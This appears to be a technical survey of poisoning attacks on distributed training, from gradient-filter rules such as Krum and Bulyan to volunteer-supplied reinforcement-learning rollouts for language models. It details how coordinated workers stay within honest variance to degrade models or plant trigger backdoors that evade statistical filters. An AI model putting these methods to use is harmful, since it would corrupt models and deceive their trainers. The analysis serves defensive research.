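# Poisoning attacks that stay within the honest range: from gradient filters to reinforcement learning rollouts

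## How contributions from untrusted workers are combined and filtered

In a poisoning attack on distributed training, some of the machines that help train a model send bad contributions to change what it learns. Large models train on many machines at once, and some projects accept machines from unvetted volunteers or paid strangers. Whoever runs the training usually defends against poisoning by comparing the contributions statistically and discarding those that look unusual. To evade this filter, an attacker can stay within the honest range, sending contributions that differ from the honest ones by no more than the honest ones differ among themselves. Researchers first studied such attacks on systems whose machines exchange gradients, and have since turned to systems whose machines exchange text written by a language model.

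The older setting is distributed gradient descent. Training adjusts a model's parameters, a long list of numbers, to reduce a loss, which measures the model's errors on data. The gradient is a vector with one entry per parameter. It points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest, so a small step the other way reduces the loss. In each round, a central trainer sends the current parameters x to n workers. Each worker estimates the gradient on its own random sample of the data and sends back the estimate V as its update. The trainer combines the n updates with an aggregation rule F and takes a step, xₜ₊₁ = xₜ − γ · F(V₁, …, Vₙ), where γ sets the size of the step. F is usually the average, which cancels much of the sampling error. *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* (Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues, 2017) proved that a single bad worker can make the average, or any other fixed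 weighted sum, equal any vector it chooses. To make the average equal a vector U, the attacker sends n times U minus the sum of everyone else's updates. For example, if four honest workers send numbers that add up to 4.3 and the attacker, the fifth worker, wants an average of −1, it sends −9.3.

In distributed computing, a Byzantine worker is a faulty participant that may send anything. The term covers crashes and broken hardware as well as malice, but the proofs assume malice. In Blanchard and colleagues' model, Byzantine workers know the aggregation rule and what the honest workers have sent, and they coordinate with each other. *The Hidden Vulnerability of Distributed Learning in Byzantium* (El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and Rouault, 2018) describes this adversary as omniscient but not omnipotent. It cannot alter the trainer's state, impersonate other workers or delay their messages, so it acts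 only through the updates of the f workers it controls.

### Four rules and one small example

Suppose the model has a single parameter and five workers send the updates 0.9, 1.0, 1.1, 1.3 and 10, the last from a Byzantine worker. The average of the four honest updates is 1.075. The average of all five is 2.86, of which the Byzantine update contributes 2.

The coordinate-wise median treats each parameter separately and takes the middle one of the n values that the workers sent for it. Here that is 1.1, and it would still be 1.1 if the bad worker had sent ten million. The coordinate-wise trimmed mean also treats each parameter separately, but it removes the largest fraction β of the values and the smallest fraction β, then averages the rest. With β at one fifth, it drops 0.9 and 10 and returns 1.13. *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2018) analyzes both rules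 as defined here. Both need an honest majority. As long as fewer than half of the workers are bad, the median cannot lie outside the range of honest values. The trimmed mean gives the same protection if β is at least the fraction of bad workers, because any bad value that survives the trimming then has honest values on both sides of it. Trimming also discards some honest values, such as the 0.9 in this example.

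Krum works on whole updates. For each update Vᵢ the trainer finds the n − f − 2 other updates closest to it and adds up the squared distances to them:

s(i) = Σ ‖Vᵢ − Vⱼ‖², summed over the n − f − 2 nearest neighbors j.

Krum outputs the single update with the lowest score. With five workers and f = 1, it scores each update against its two nearest neighbors. The updates 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.3 score 0.05, 0.02, 0.05 and 0.13, and the update 10 scores about 155, so Krum picks 1.0.

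Blanchard and colleagues show that two Byzantine workers can defeat a simpler rule, which keeps the update with the smallest summed squared distance to all the others. One worker sends a distant update, which shifts the mean of all the updates towards it, and the other sends exactly that mean. With the same four honest values, if one bad worker sends 100, the other can send 20.86 and have it selected. Krum scores each update only by its distances to near neighbors, so the distant update no longer helps the other one.

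Krum's guarantee requires 2f + 2 < n. In the five-worker example, setting f = 2 breaks this condition, and each update is scored against only one neighbor. If two bad workers both send 10, the distance between their updates is zero, so both score zero and Krum picks 10. When the condition holds, every neighbor list is longer than f, so the bad workers can't fill one on their own.

There is a further condition, which concerns how much honest workers disagree. Blanchard and colleagues count a rule as resilient only if its output, on average, has a positive inner product with the true gradient. (The inner product of two vectors is positive when they point broadly the same way and negative when they oppose each other.) Their proof for Krum works only if the typical distance between an honest update and the true gradient is smaller than the gradient's own length divided by a factor η, where

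η² = 2 · [n − f + (f(n − f − 2) + f²(n − f − 1)) / (n − 2f − 2)].

For 50 workers of which 10 are bad, η is about 20. Honest updates would then have to lie within roughly a twentieth of the gradient's length from the true gradient, which is a strict requirement. Workers can reduce the typical distance by averaging over more data, and it shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of the sample size.

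Papers differ slightly in how many neighbors Krum counts. Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues (2026), in *Byzantine Machine Learning*, use one more, and their version picks 1.1 in the example. They also report that practitioners mostly prefer an extension, MultiKrum, which averages the m updates with the lowest scores. With m = 4, it returns 1.075 here, exactly the honest average. MultiKrum had been in use for years before Bareilles and colleagues gave the first proof that it is robust. They also restate that no rule can be robust unless n > 2f.

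Bulyan addresses a weakness in using Euclidean distance to compare updates. In a model with a million parameters, two updates that differ by 1 on every parameter are 1,000 apart, and so are two updates that differ by 1,000 on one parameter and agree on the rest. Krum cannot distinguish these cases. El Mhamdi and colleagues exploited this by putting a large error into a single parameter while keeping the update as a whole close enough to the others to be selected. Training still converged, as the proofs guaranteed, but to a useless model. Bulyan, their defense, has two stages. The trainer first applies a rule such as Krum repeatedly, moving the chosen update into a selection set each time, until the set holds n − 2f updates. Then, for each parameter separately, it averages the n − 4f selected values closest to their median. Bulyan requires n ≥ 4f + 3, a stricter condition than Krum's, so it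 needs seven workers to tolerate one bad one and cannot run on the example.

| Rule | Requirement | Most bad workers among 50 | Output on the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | f = 0 | 0 | 2.86 |
| Median | n > 2f | 24 | 1.1 |
| Trimmed mean | n > 2f, with at least f values cut from each end | 24 | 1.13 |
| Krum | n > 2f + 2 | 23 | 1.0 |
| Bulyan | n ≥ 4f + 3 | 11 | too few workers |

All of these filters judge an update only by its distance from the others. The trainer never learns what data a worker used, or whether it used any. If the fifth worker in the example had sent 1.3 instead of 10, the filters could not have distinguished it from the honest worker that sent 1.3. *Cronus* (Chang, Shejwalkar and colleagues, 2019) describes the intuition that benign updates lie close together and malicious ones lie farther from the center. This is a reasonable guess about an attacker who doesn't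 try to hide. It also fits the common observation that gradient descent tolerates a little random noise, which suggests that changes small enough to pass for noise are harmless. But *A Little Is Enough* (Baruch, Baruch and Goldberg, 2019) observed that every defense then in the literature assumed that harm requires large changes, and showed that small coordinated shifts get past those defenses.

### Rollouts in place of gradients

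The gradients of a model with 32 billion parameters take up 128 gigabytes at 32-bit precision, according to *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (Miahi and Belilovsky, 2026). Sending them once over a connection of 100 megabits per second would take nearly three hours. Reinforcement learning of language models offers outside machines work that requires sending much less data.

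In reinforcement learning, the model being trained is called the policy because it defines a probability distribution over outputs for any given prompt. A rollout is one complete output sampled from the policy, such as a worked answer to a math problem. It consists of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. An automatic checker then assigns the rollout a reward, for instance by comparing the final answer with the known one or by running code against tests. The reward is often 1 for correct and 0 for incorrect. Training makes the policy more likely to produce the kinds of output that earned a high reward.

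Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced with its DeepSeekMath model, is the dominant algorithm for training reasoning models in this way. For each prompt the policy produces a group of G rollouts with rewards r₁, …, r_G. The advantage of rollout i is its reward minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r)) / std(r).

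*Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) states the formula in this form for rewards of 0 and 1. Older methods needed a second network to predict the expected reward on a prompt, but this method estimates it from the other answers to the same prompt. The training step raises the probability of tokens in rollouts with a positive advantage and lowers it in rollouts with a negative advantage. A safeguard called clipping limits how much the training objective can improve from moving these probabilities in one step.

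If 4 of 16 answers are correct, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each correct answer gets an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. If only one of the 16 is correct, it gets 3.87 and the others get −0.26. A rare correct answer therefore has a strong influence on the model. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) lists as one of the method's biases that dividing by the standard deviation gives extra weight to prompts on which nearly all the answers are right or nearly all are wrong. When all 16 answers get the same reward, every advantage is zero and the prompt contributes nothing. A rollout's advantage therefore always depends on the other rollouts in its group.

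A rollout is text, so even an answer of ten thousand tokens takes up only tens of kilobytes, and a machine can generate it without communicating with any other. Generating rollouts also takes most of the computation. *INTELLECT-2* (Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues, 2025) describes a training run by Prime Intellect in which people anywhere could use their own hardware to help improve a model of 32 billion parameters. Each training round used 4,096 rollouts, 16 answers to each of 256 prompts, and generating them took about four times as much computation as the training itself. Outside workers sent in the rollouts, validators checked them, and a trusted cluster computed every gradient. The cluster also discarded prompts whose answers had all earned the same reward and requested more until the batch was full, which gave the outside machines more work.

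The larger transfers go from the learner to the workers, which need the current policy to sample from it. In INTELLECT-2, each new version weighed 62 gigabytes and took 14 minutes on average to reach the workers, so they generated with weights two or more steps old. In smaller preliminary experiments, delays of up to four steps had not hurt learning. *Train High, Ship Low* (2026) describes the same arrangement as general practice in decentralized systems. Workers send rollouts to a learner, the learner sends new weights back to every worker, and the designers set an explicit limit on how stale a worker's copy may be. The weight transfers are also getting smaller. Ruan, Luo and colleagues (2026) found in *AuroraRL* that only about 1% of the parameters change in a typical step, and by sending just the changes they cut the transfer for a model of 8 billion parameters by a factor of 79. Miahi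 and Belilovsky report a reduction of more than a hundredfold using the same principle.

Distributed training can run entirely on trusted machines. Ruan and colleagues cite a model from the coding company Cursor that was trained across three regions of graphics processors because no single region had enough capacity. But the same economics make it attractive to accept rollouts from anyone with a suitable machine. Such a worker may supply rewards as well as text. In *ECHO-2* (2026), a system with one central learner and a distributed fleet of rollout workers, the rollouts arrive with their rewards already attached.

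### Who answers which prompts, and with which model

Blagoev, Ersoy and Chen (2025), in *Hail to the Thief*, distinguish two ways of dividing rollouts among workers. In a vertical network, each worker picks its own prompts and writes all the rollouts for them. In a horizontal network, all workers receive the same prompts, and each writes a few of the rollouts for every prompt. If four workers share a batch of 32 prompts with 12 rollouts each, a worker writes 12 rollouts for each of 8 prompts in the vertical network, or 3 for each of the 32 prompts in the horizontal one. Either way, it supplies 96 of the 384 rollouts.

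If one of the four workers is Byzantine, the attacker share (the fraction of all contributions that the attacker supplies) is 25% in both cases, as it would be with two bad workers out of eight. In a vertical network, a bad worker writes whole groups, so it controls the mean and standard deviation against which GRPO measures each of its rollouts. In a horizontal network, honest workers write nine of the twelve answers in every group, so the attacker can influence those statistics but not control them. Choosing prompts would give an attacker a separate power, which a designer can remove. In INTELLECT-2, different workers answered different prompts, but a formula assigned them based on the worker's address and the training step, and validators repeated the calculation to check. This was meant to stop workers from picking easy problems.

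Networks also differ in whether all participants train the same model. INTELLECT-2 distributed copies of one policy. In the system described in *Sharing is Caring* (Amico, Andrade and colleagues, 2025), built at the company Gensyn, each machine trains its own model, whose size and design the owner chooses. It broadcasts some of its questions in plain text, with the correct answers and its own rollouts. Other machines pick from this pool, compute the rewards themselves and train on a mixture of their own and borrowed rollouts. In a controlled test with eight small models, an even mixture earned 94% more total reward over the run than training alone. Using three borrowed rollouts for every one of the model's own worked less well and made performance oscillate strongly. The team suspects this was partly because the better models were learning from the answers of the worse ones. Thousands of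 volunteers' machines later joined a public trial.

When participants run identical copies of a model, each can run a submitted answer through its own copy and see how probable each token was. This calculation is of little use when the models differ, because an answer that is improbable under one model may be ordinary for the model that generated it. The Gensyn system therefore lets each machine treat a rollout from another machine as if its own policy had produced it, however unlikely that would have been.

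## Small coordinated shifts within the honest variance

Honest workers send different gradients because each computes its gradient on a different random sample of the data. For a single parameter, their values scatter around a mean μ with a standard deviation σ. A submitted value lies inside the honest spread if it is no further from μ than honest values often are, say one or two σ. If the values follow a normal distribution, about 16% lie more than 1σ above the mean and about 4% lie more than 1.75σ above it. In a model with a million parameters, each honest worker therefore sends about 40,000 values that are more than 1.75σ above the mean, so a trainer can't reject a worker just for sending such values.

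An update can be inside the spread in two senses. Each of its values may be close to the mean for that parameter, or its overall distance from the mean update may be no greater than an honest worker's. With d parameters that all have the same σ, an honest update lies about σ√d from the mean, which is 1,000σ for a million parameters. A shift of 1σ on every parameter is inside the spread in both senses, but an error of 1,000σ on a single parameter is inside only in the second, so Krum may accept it while the median and the trimmed mean discard it.

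The attack by Baruch and colleagues, which later papers call ALIE after the paper's title, relies on small errors in many parameters. An honest worker's errors change direction from round to round and mostly cancel, but bad workers can agree to push every parameter the same way in every round. After 100 rounds, random errors of 1σ typically add up to about 10σ, while a constant shift of 1σ adds up to 100σ. As the model moves away from a good solution, the honest gradient pushes the model back, and training stalls roughly where that gradient and the shift in the combined update cancel out.

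### How large the shift can be

The f bad workers first do their work honestly, each on its own sample, and pool the results to estimate μ and σ for every parameter. They don't need to see what the other workers send. Baruch and colleagues present this as the first attack on distributed learning that works without that knowledge, although El Mhamdi and colleagues had mentioned in passing that their own attack could too.

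The attacker then works out how many honest workers it needs on its side. Suppose all the bad workers send the same value v, somewhat above the mean. The median will equal v if the bad workers and the honest workers above v together form a majority of all n workers. The number of honest workers required is

s = ⌊n/2 + 1⌋ − f,

where the brackets mean rounding down. The attacker looks for the largest z such that s honest workers should still lie further out than μ + zσ. Every bad worker then sends μ + zσ for every parameter. Sending μ − zσ would work equally well because the distribution is symmetric.

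With 50 workers, 24 of them bad, s is 2. If two honest values lie above v, the sorted list consists of 24 honest values, 24 copies of v and the two high values. Both middle values are v, so the median is v. A trimmed mean that drops 24 values from each end keeps only those two middle values, so it also returns v.

To find z, the first preprint requires Φ(z) < (n − s)/n, where Φ(z) is the proportion of a normal distribution that lies below z. Here that is 48/50, or 0.96, and z is 1.75. But only honest workers can be among those that happen to lie further out, and 4% of 26 honest workers is one worker, when the attacker needs two. Counting over the honest workers alone gives

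Φ(z) < (n − f − s)/(n − f),

which is 24/26, or 0.923, and z falls to 1.43. The later version of the paper evidently made this correction. In the reviews that NeurIPS (2019), the conference that accepted it, published alongside it, one reviewer writes out the condition in this form. *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Learning via ClippedGossip* (2022) attributes the same formula to Baruch and colleagues, and Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, a benchmark of poisoning attacks and defenses, give an equivalent one.

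| Workers | Bad workers | Honest workers needed further out | z in the first preprint | z over honest workers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 24 | 2 of 26 | 1.75 | 1.43 |
| 51 | 12 | 14 of 39 | 0.60 | 0.36 |
| 51 | 10 | 16 of 41 | 0.49 | 0.28 |

Even the corrected z succeeds only on average. If the values are normal and the attacker knows μ and σ exactly, the chance that at least two of the 26 honest workers lie beyond 1.43σ is about 60% for any given parameter. For 1.75σ it is about 28%, which is hard to reconcile with the preprint's "high probability". When fewer than two do, the attacker loses little, because the middle of the list then contains the highest honest values. Even if all 24 bad workers sent ten million, the median would be the average of the two highest honest values, typically about 1.8σ above the mean.

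So subtlety gains an attacker nothing against the median alone. But a subtle update also gets past rules based on distance, so the attacker does not need to know which rule the trainer uses.

With 12 bad workers out of 51, the attacker needs 14 of the 39 honest workers to have values further from the mean than its own, and z drops to 0.36. The experiments used much larger shifts of 1.5σ with 12 bad workers and 1σ with about ten, a fifth of the total. With ten, only six or seven of the 41 honest values would normally lie above 1σ, but the attacker would need 16 to make the median one of its own values. The experiments therefore measure the harm such shifts do but don't show that the attacker ever controlled the median. Ten bad values on the high side would still move the median to the 26th smallest of the 41 honest values, about 0.3σ above the mean.

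### Why Krum selects the malicious update

Krum relies on an honest update near the center having the closest neighbors. In high dimensions, no honest update is near the center, because each worker's small errors accumulate over all d parameters. If errors are independent between workers, the average squared distance between two honest updates is 2dσ², since both contribute noise. An update at μ + zσ has no noise of its own, so its average squared distance to an honest update is (1 + z²)dσ². With a million parameters, two honest updates are about 1,414σ apart, while an update shifted by 0.5σ on every parameter is only about 1,118σ from each of them. Krum would tend to select the shifted update even if only one worker sent it.

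At z = 1 the two distances are equal, and Krum selects a malicious update because the malicious updates are identical. With ten malicious workers among 51, Krum adds up each update's squared distances to its 39 nearest neighbors and picks the update with the lowest total. The total is about 78dσ² for an honest update. For a malicious one it is about 60dσ², because nine of the neighbors are copies at distance zero. Even when only 5% of the workers were malicious, Krum's accuracy on the image task CIFAR-10 fell by 33%.

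The same arithmetic predicts that 12 bad workers among 51 lose this advantage when z exceeds about 1.36. Yet Baruch and colleagues report that Krum selected the malicious update at a z of 1.5 on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, so the calculation is only a rough guide for real updates.

Bulyan was meant to combine the strengths of Krum and the trimmed mean, but Krum's weakness against this attack also weakens the second stage, which examines each parameter. With 51 workers and f = 12, Krum fills a selection set of 27 updates. If all 12 malicious updates get in, the attacker's share rises from 24% to 44%, and only two of the 15 selected honest workers need to lie further from the mean than the malicious updates. The attacker can then use a z of about 1.1, if those 15 are as widely spread as honest workers in general.

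The attack that El Mhamdi and colleagues had published a year earlier instead concentrates the same allowed distance in a single parameter. The bad workers send the average of the honest updates with a large number γ added to that parameter. The squared distance to an honest update is then about dσ² + γ², so γ can reach about σ√d before the malicious update is further from the honest updates than they are from each other. With more copies of the malicious update, γ can be somewhat larger.

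On MNIST, with 30 honest workers and 27 bad ones, El Mhamdi and colleagues ran this attack for only the first 50 rounds, and the model trained with Krum was still useless after 1,000. On CIFAR-10, with 21 honest workers and 18 bad ones that attacked throughout training, Krum lost 33% of its accuracy. The damage depended on the learning rate, which sets the size of each step. In an MNIST test with nine bad workers among 39, Krum failed at a learning rate of 1 but withstood the attack at 0.2, though training was much slower.

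Bulyan stopped this attack because its second stage checks each parameter separately, where an error of hundreds of σ stands out. *Byzantine Accountability Without Consensus* (2026) repeated the test with 16 workers, three of them malicious. MultiKrum selected all three of their updates, which moved the attacked parameter by about 2.3, while Bulyan reduced the deviation to 0.00. The second stage has no such outlier to detect when an attack shifts a million parameters by 1σ each.

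### What the 2019 experiments measured

Baruch and colleagues trained two small image classifiers, each with 51 workers. The MNIST model had about 80,000 parameters and reached 96.1% accuracy without an attack. The CIFAR-10 model, which sorted small color pictures into ten classes, had about a million parameters and reached 59.6%.

They first measured how harmful a shift is when it reaches the model undiluted, by having every worker send it.

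| Shift applied by all workers | MNIST accuracy | CIFAR-10 accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| none | 96.1% | 59.6% |
| 0.5σ | 89.0% | 28.4% |
| 1σ | 82.4% | 20.9% |
| 1.5σ | 77.8% | 17.5% |

A shift of half a standard deviation (σ) was enough to halve the accuracy on CIFAR-10. Baruch and colleagues attribute the difference between CIFAR-10 and MNIST to how much the honest workers disagree. MNIST is easy, so the workers soon agree on the direction of the gradient. This makes σ small, so a shift measured in σ is small too.

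In the main CIFAR-10 experiment, only 20% of the workers were malicious, and they shifted every parameter by 1σ. The accuracy losses below are relative to 59.6%, and the last column shows the accuracy each loss implies.

| Aggregation rule | Loss of accuracy | Accuracy left, roughly |
|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 28% | 43% |
| Trimmed mean | 45% | 33% |
| Bulyan | 52% | 29% |
| Krum | 66% | 20% |

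Krum did about as badly as if every worker had sent the shifted update, which suggests that it selected a malicious update nearly every time. Bulyan's loss matches the loss when all workers shift their updates by 0.5σ. The trimmed mean here is the variant that Bulyan uses. It averages the n − 2f values nearest the median, and that average included many honest values along with the malicious ones. The four rules ranked in the same order on MNIST, with 24% of the workers malicious and a shift of 1.5σ.

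Plain averaging did best because it gives every update the same weight, so it can't increase the attacker's share. If a fifth of the workers shift their updates by 1σ, the average moves by 0.2σ. In the MNIST experiment, 24% of the workers shifted theirs by 1.5σ, which moved the average by 0.36σ and barely reduced accuracy. A filter that removes honest updates while keeping malicious ones raises the attacker's share, and Krum raises it to 100% whenever it selects a malicious update.

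This isn't a reason to go back to averaging, because a single worker can completely control an average by sending a large enough number. Baruch and colleagues suggest that an attacker who doesn't know which rule the trainer uses could have one worker send such a number while the others send the small shift. The large number would ruin an average, and if a filter removed it, the small shifts would still remain.

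The attack is consistent with the proofs behind the filters. For 50 workers with ten bad ones, Krum's guarantee requires honest updates to lie within about a twentieth of the gradient's length from the true gradient. A shift of 1σ on every parameter is as long as a typical honest error, so under that condition it would be only about a twentieth as long as the gradient and could hardly slow training. The attack works when honest workers disagree by much more than that, as they easily do when each uses a small sample or when the gradient has shrunk late in training. In their published abstract, Baruch and colleagues likewise make the attack conditional on a high enough variance between the workers' gradients.

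One NeurIPS reviewer asked whether the main result was therefore a tautology, since it says that defenses fail outside their own assumptions. That seems too harsh, because the experiments show how far training on standard tasks with an ordinary sample size can be from the conditions in the proofs. But the reviewer was right that the variance itself should have been analyzed. The paper reports accuracies at several values of z but no measurements of how σ compares with the gradient.

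Other reviewers objected to the small models and the single fixed arrangement of workers. One pointed out that the paper doesn't state whether the 12 bad workers in the experiments relied only on their own data, as the claim about limited knowledge requires. This matters because an average over 12 workers has a typical error of 0.29σ on each parameter, nearly as large as the 0.36σ the formula permits.

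A reviewer also pointed out that Baruch and colleagues had overlooked DRACO, a defense that relies on redundant gradient computations and makes no assumption about what bad workers send. So not every existing defense assumed that harmful changes were large.

### Using the spread to plant a backdoor

Lowering a model's accuracy has little lasting value for an attacker, because the trainer will notice and can exclude workers to find out which are responsible. Baruch and colleagues considered a backdoor the more interesting aim. A model with a backdoor behaves normally on ordinary inputs but gives the attacker's chosen answer when a particular trigger is present.

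For this purpose the attacker doesn't push every parameter to the edge of the permitted range. It starts from the estimated mean μ and trains the model on examples that contain the trigger, using the loss

α · ℓ_backdoor + (1 − α) · ℓ_Δ.

The term ℓ_backdoor measures how often the model fails to give the attacker's answer. The term ℓ_Δ is the sum over all parameters of the squared change divided by (zσ)². It stays close to zero for changes well inside the range and grows quickly for changes beyond it. Finally, the attacker clips each parameter to between μ − zσ and μ + zσ, and all the bad workers send the result. The direction of the change now differs between parameters, depending on what helps the backdoor.

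In the experiments, 12 of the 51 workers were malicious, and z was only 0.2. The trigger was a bright 5-by-5-pixel square in the upper left corner, which was supposed to make the model assign any picture containing it to class 0.

| Aggregation rule | Trigger works, MNIST | Trigger works, CIFAR-10 | Ordinary images correct, MNIST | Ordinary images correct, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | – | – | 96.1% | 59.6% |
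| Plain averaging | 36.9% | 7.3% | 96.0% | 59.1% |
| Trimmed mean | 100% | 80.7% | 95.3% | 55.6% |
| Krum | 100% | 95.1% | 95.2% | 52.5% |
| Bulyan | 99.9% | 84.3% | 95.3% | 51.9% |

On MNIST the backdoor worked almost perfectly against all three filters and lowered ordinary accuracy by less than one percentage point. On CIFAR-10 accuracy fell by four to eight points, a drop that a trainer might still overlook on a new task where nobody knows what accuracy to expect. Averaging again diluted the attack. Its success rate on CIFAR-10 was 7.3%, below the 10% expected from guessing among ten classes, so the trigger had no visible effect.

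A somewhat more aggressive attack also works against averaging. With z = 1 and α = 0.5 on MNIST, the trigger worked every time in the model trained by averaging, which still classified 95.6% of ordinary images correctly. Models trained with the filters were less accurate on ordinary images.

Making the models misclassify one specific image was even easier. They gave the attacker's answer more than 95% of the time, and lost less than 1% accuracy on MNIST and up to 9% on CIFAR-10.

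These results deserve more attention than the lost accuracy. A shift of 0.2σ is below even the cautious 0.36σ in the corrected formula, and too small to distinguish from sampling error in a single parameter. The shift works because the attacker chooses a pattern across many parameters, while the median and the trimmed mean are computed separately for each parameter.

### Identical updates are easy to find

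In the attack as published, the bad workers all send the same million numbers. Honest workers with different samples practically never do this, so a trainer who looks for duplicates would catch all the bad workers in the first round.

An attacker can respond by having each bad worker add its own random noise. This barely weakens the attack against the median, because all that matters there is how many values lie on the high side. It weakens the attack more against Krum. If the noise has a standard deviation of τσ, the squared distance between two bad updates rises from zero to 2τ²dσ², and the squared distance from a bad update to an honest one becomes (1 + z² + τ²)dσ².

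At τ = 1, the bad updates are as far from each other as honest updates are, but they are further from the honest updates than the honest updates are from each other, so Krum discards them. A compromise such as z = τ = 0.7 puts them at nearly the normal distance from honest updates, while the squared distance between two bad updates is still only half the normal value, so Krum would continue to favor them.

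The noise hides the duplicates but does not remove the shift that the bad workers share. If the trainer subtracts the mean from every update, the remainders of two honest updates should be almost perpendicular in a high-dimensional space, because their errors are unrelated. The remainders of two bad updates share a component, and in the compromise just described the cosine of the angle between them is about 0.5, where 0 means perpendicular and 1 means the same direction. A trainer could in principle detect far weaker resemblances than this, but honest errors are not fully independent, so some honest workers resemble each other too and the trainer needs a threshold.

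Zhang and colleagues describe several defenses that look for such resemblance. FoolsGold adds up each worker's updates over many rounds, computes the cosine between workers, and reduces the weight of those that are too similar. It assumes that honest workers hold different kinds of data and therefore differ more than an attacker's workers do. Baruch and colleagues had dismissed it because, in the setting they attack, all workers sample the same data, so honest updates also resemble each other. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, FoolsGold averaged 70.3% accuracy on MNIST over eight attacks on the updates, and it failed to run on CIFAR-10 because its settings didn't carry over.

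DnC, short for divide and conquer, fits the problem better. It subtracts the mean from a random subset of the parameters, finds the direction in which the updates vary most, and discards the updates that lie furthest along it. A shift shared by a fifth of the workers tends to create such a direction. Over the same eight attacks, DnC averaged 83.3% on MNIST and 69.8% on CIFAR-10, compared with 58.4% and 60.2% for Krum. These averages don't isolate ALIE, but they suggest that a trainer gains a lot by looking at how updates vary together. They also don't show what happens when an attacker knows about the test and spreads its shift over several directions.

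### How the attack fares in later evaluations

ALIE is still a standard test for new defenses, but its reputation is now more mixed. In the benchmark by Zhang and colleagues, it reduced accuracy on MNIST from 95.1% to 57.6%, averaged over all the defenses they tried. On CIFAR-10, where they used a larger modern network, accuracy fell only from 71.2% to 70.1%. This reverses the 2019 result, in which CIFAR-10 was much easier to attack.

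Zhang and colleagues blame the formula, which gave values of z too small to do harm on CIFAR-10, and conclude that an attacker has to tune z by hand. The calculation above supports their conclusion. For ten bad workers among 51, the corrected formula gives a z of 0.28, while the CIFAR-10 experiment that made the attack famous used a z of 1.

The attack's effect also depends on how the data are distributed among workers. When all workers held the same mix of classes and sent a gradient in every round, the attack reduced accuracy on MNIST from 96.9% to 88.7%. When each held a different mix, accuracy fell from 93.7% to 31.6%. Different data make honest updates differ more, which widens the range in which the attacker can operate. But even with the same mix of classes, accuracy dropped from 98.5% to 53.1% when workers trained for several steps between reports.

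Other evaluators had already stopped relying on the formula. In *Robust Collaborative Learning with Linear Gradient Overhead* (2022), the attacker searches over a grid of shifts in every round and keeps the most damaging one. *FedSECA* (2024) found the computed z ineffective with a small number of participants and set it slightly above 1. In *A Mirror Descent-Based Algorithm for Corruption-Tolerant Distributed Gradient Descent* (2024), the trimmed mean and Krum lost much of their accuracy on MNIST with z = 1.5 and 30% of the workers bad. The attack that later papers test under this name is therefore usually stronger than the published version, and surviving the published version alone is weak evidence that a defense works.

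Researchers have also adapted the attack to other kinds of training. *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Learning via ClippedGossip* describes a version for training without a central trainer, where workers exchange models directly with their neighbors. The bad workers can send each honest worker a different shift, fitted to the spread that worker sees. Some systems save bandwidth by transmitting only a random selection of parameters in each round, and in *Reconciling Communication Compression and Byzantine-Robustness in Distributed Learning* (2025) the bad workers shift only those parameters.

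Defenders can shrink the spread, for instance by having each worker average its gradients over time (momentum). Resistance to ALIE doesn't carry over to other attacks. *ByzFL* (2025), a software framework for such comparisons, tested the trimmed mean with two bad participants and data that differed strongly between participants. The trimmed mean performed well against an optimized version of ALIE but poorly against the two other attacks tested.

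## Updates that are close to the average but point the wrong way

The attack by Baruch and colleagues shifts every parameter by a fixed number of standard deviations, regardless of the gradient's direction. *Fall of Empires* (Xie, Koyejo and Gupta, 2019) describes an attack that does use the gradient's direction, called inner-product manipulation. The bad workers try to make the combined update oppose the true gradient, so that a training step raises the loss.

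Their argument begins with what earlier proofs had established. Most of those proofs limit the distance between the output F of an aggregation rule and the true gradient g. But gradient descent depends on direction. A small step of size γ changes the loss by about −γ⟨g, F⟩, where ⟨g, F⟩ is the inner product, so the loss falls only if the inner product is positive. If F lies within a distance r of g, then

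⟨g, F⟩ ≥ ‖g‖² − r‖g‖.

The right-hand side is positive as long as the gradient is longer than r. With r = 1 and a gradient of length 5, the inner product is at least 20. At a length of 0.5, the same r allows an inner product as low as −0.25. Gradients shrink towards zero as training converges, but r does not shrink at the same rate because honest workers keep disagreeing, so eventually an output can satisfy the distance bound and still point the wrong way.

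The argument is valid, though a little unfair to Krum. Blanchard and colleagues already required a positive inner product, and their proof stops applying when the gradient is small compared with the honest errors. With 11 bad workers out of 25, as in *Fall of Empires*, the proof requires the gradient to be at least about 59 times as long as a typical honest error. Xie and colleagues cite this condition and object that nothing guarantees it as the gradient shrinks. They show that attackers can exploit this gap with very simple updates, but don't claim that the earlier proofs are wrong.

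### Reversing the median

Suppose three honest workers send −0.1, 0.1 and 0.3 for some parameter, and two bad workers send −4 and −2. The honest mean is 0.1. The two bad values are the lowest of the five, so the median is the lowest honest value, −0.1, which has the opposite sign to the honest mean.

The theorem for the median generalizes this example. It assumes that honest workers outnumber bad ones by exactly one, that their values for parameter j all have the mean gⱼ, and that these values have a standard deviation of at least σ. If every parameter satisfies

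|gⱼ| < σ / √(n − f − 1),

then some set of malicious updates gives the expected median a negative inner product with g. The attacker places all its values below the honest ones where gⱼ is positive and above them where gⱼ is negative. The median is then the lowest or highest honest value, which according to the proof lies on average at least σ/√(n − f − 1) away from the mean.

With 13 honest workers and 12 bad ones, the limit is 0.29σ. This is very cautious for normally distributed values, because the lowest of 13 such values is on average 1.67σ below the mean. The attack can therefore reverse the update to any parameter whose gradient is smaller than 1.67σ.

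For skewed values, however, the theorem is false as stated. Suppose an honest worker's value is 100 with probability 1% and 0 otherwise. The mean is 1 and the standard deviation is 9.95, so the condition holds, since 1 is less than 2.87. But no honest value is negative, so with an honest majority the median can't be negative either. The proof wrongly applies an inequality about the spread within a particular sample to the standard deviation of the whole distribution. Rare large values raise that standard deviation but are missing from most samples.

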